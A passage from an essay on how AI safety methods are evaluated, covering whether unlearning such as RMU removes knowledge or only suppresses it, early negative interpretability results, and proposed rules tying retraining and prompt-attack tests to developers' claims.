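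However, suppressing knowledge may be enough against attackers who can only write prompts, and RMU resisted such attacks fairly well. If regulators or company rules had required proof that the knowledge was removed, a company with a closed model would have had to give up a useful safeguard, possibly with nothing better to replace it.

A quick negative result can also be wrong, or right only about an early version of a method. Early comparisons found that sparse autoencoders steered models less well than simple baselines. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) revisits this result on Gemma 2 9B with better-chosen and better-described features, and several sets of these features matched a fine-tuning baseline. Researchers also found almost no understandable neurons in the last layer of an early image model, and much of the field stopped trying to read neurons directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*,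 an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire blames flaws in that model's design and weak tools. He finds that with ordinary design improvements, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. He calls this a working hypothesis, but if he is right, the early negative result delayed the field by years.

Nanda's team accepts some of this risk. It aims to find out within two weeks whether a research direction is working, and drops it if there are no promising signs. The team concedes that the most important discoveries might come from the open-ended work that such deadlines cut short, and its members disagree about how much of that work to do. The deadline makes more sense for a developer choosing a safeguard than for the field as a whole, since others can continue working on a method the developer rejects.

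A fixed list of checks could also stop being informative once developers optimise for it. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* raises this objection to the proxy tasks in Nanda's approach, and it applies at least as well here. A developer could train a model until it passes a particular retraining test and still not know how the model would respond to other kinds of retraining.

The requirement should therefore depend on what the developer claims and who will have access to the model. Developers who claim to have removed a behaviour, or who plan to publish the weights, should have to show that the behaviour doesn't return after retraining on unrelated data that outsiders choose. If they claim only that users can't get at the knowledge through prompts, the model should be tested against strong prompt attacks instead, and they should say that the knowledge may still be there. A failed check would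 then usually narrow the claim without ending work on the technique. Under these rules, RMU could have served as a safeguard for closed models, but its developers would have had to withdraw their recommendation to use it on open ones.
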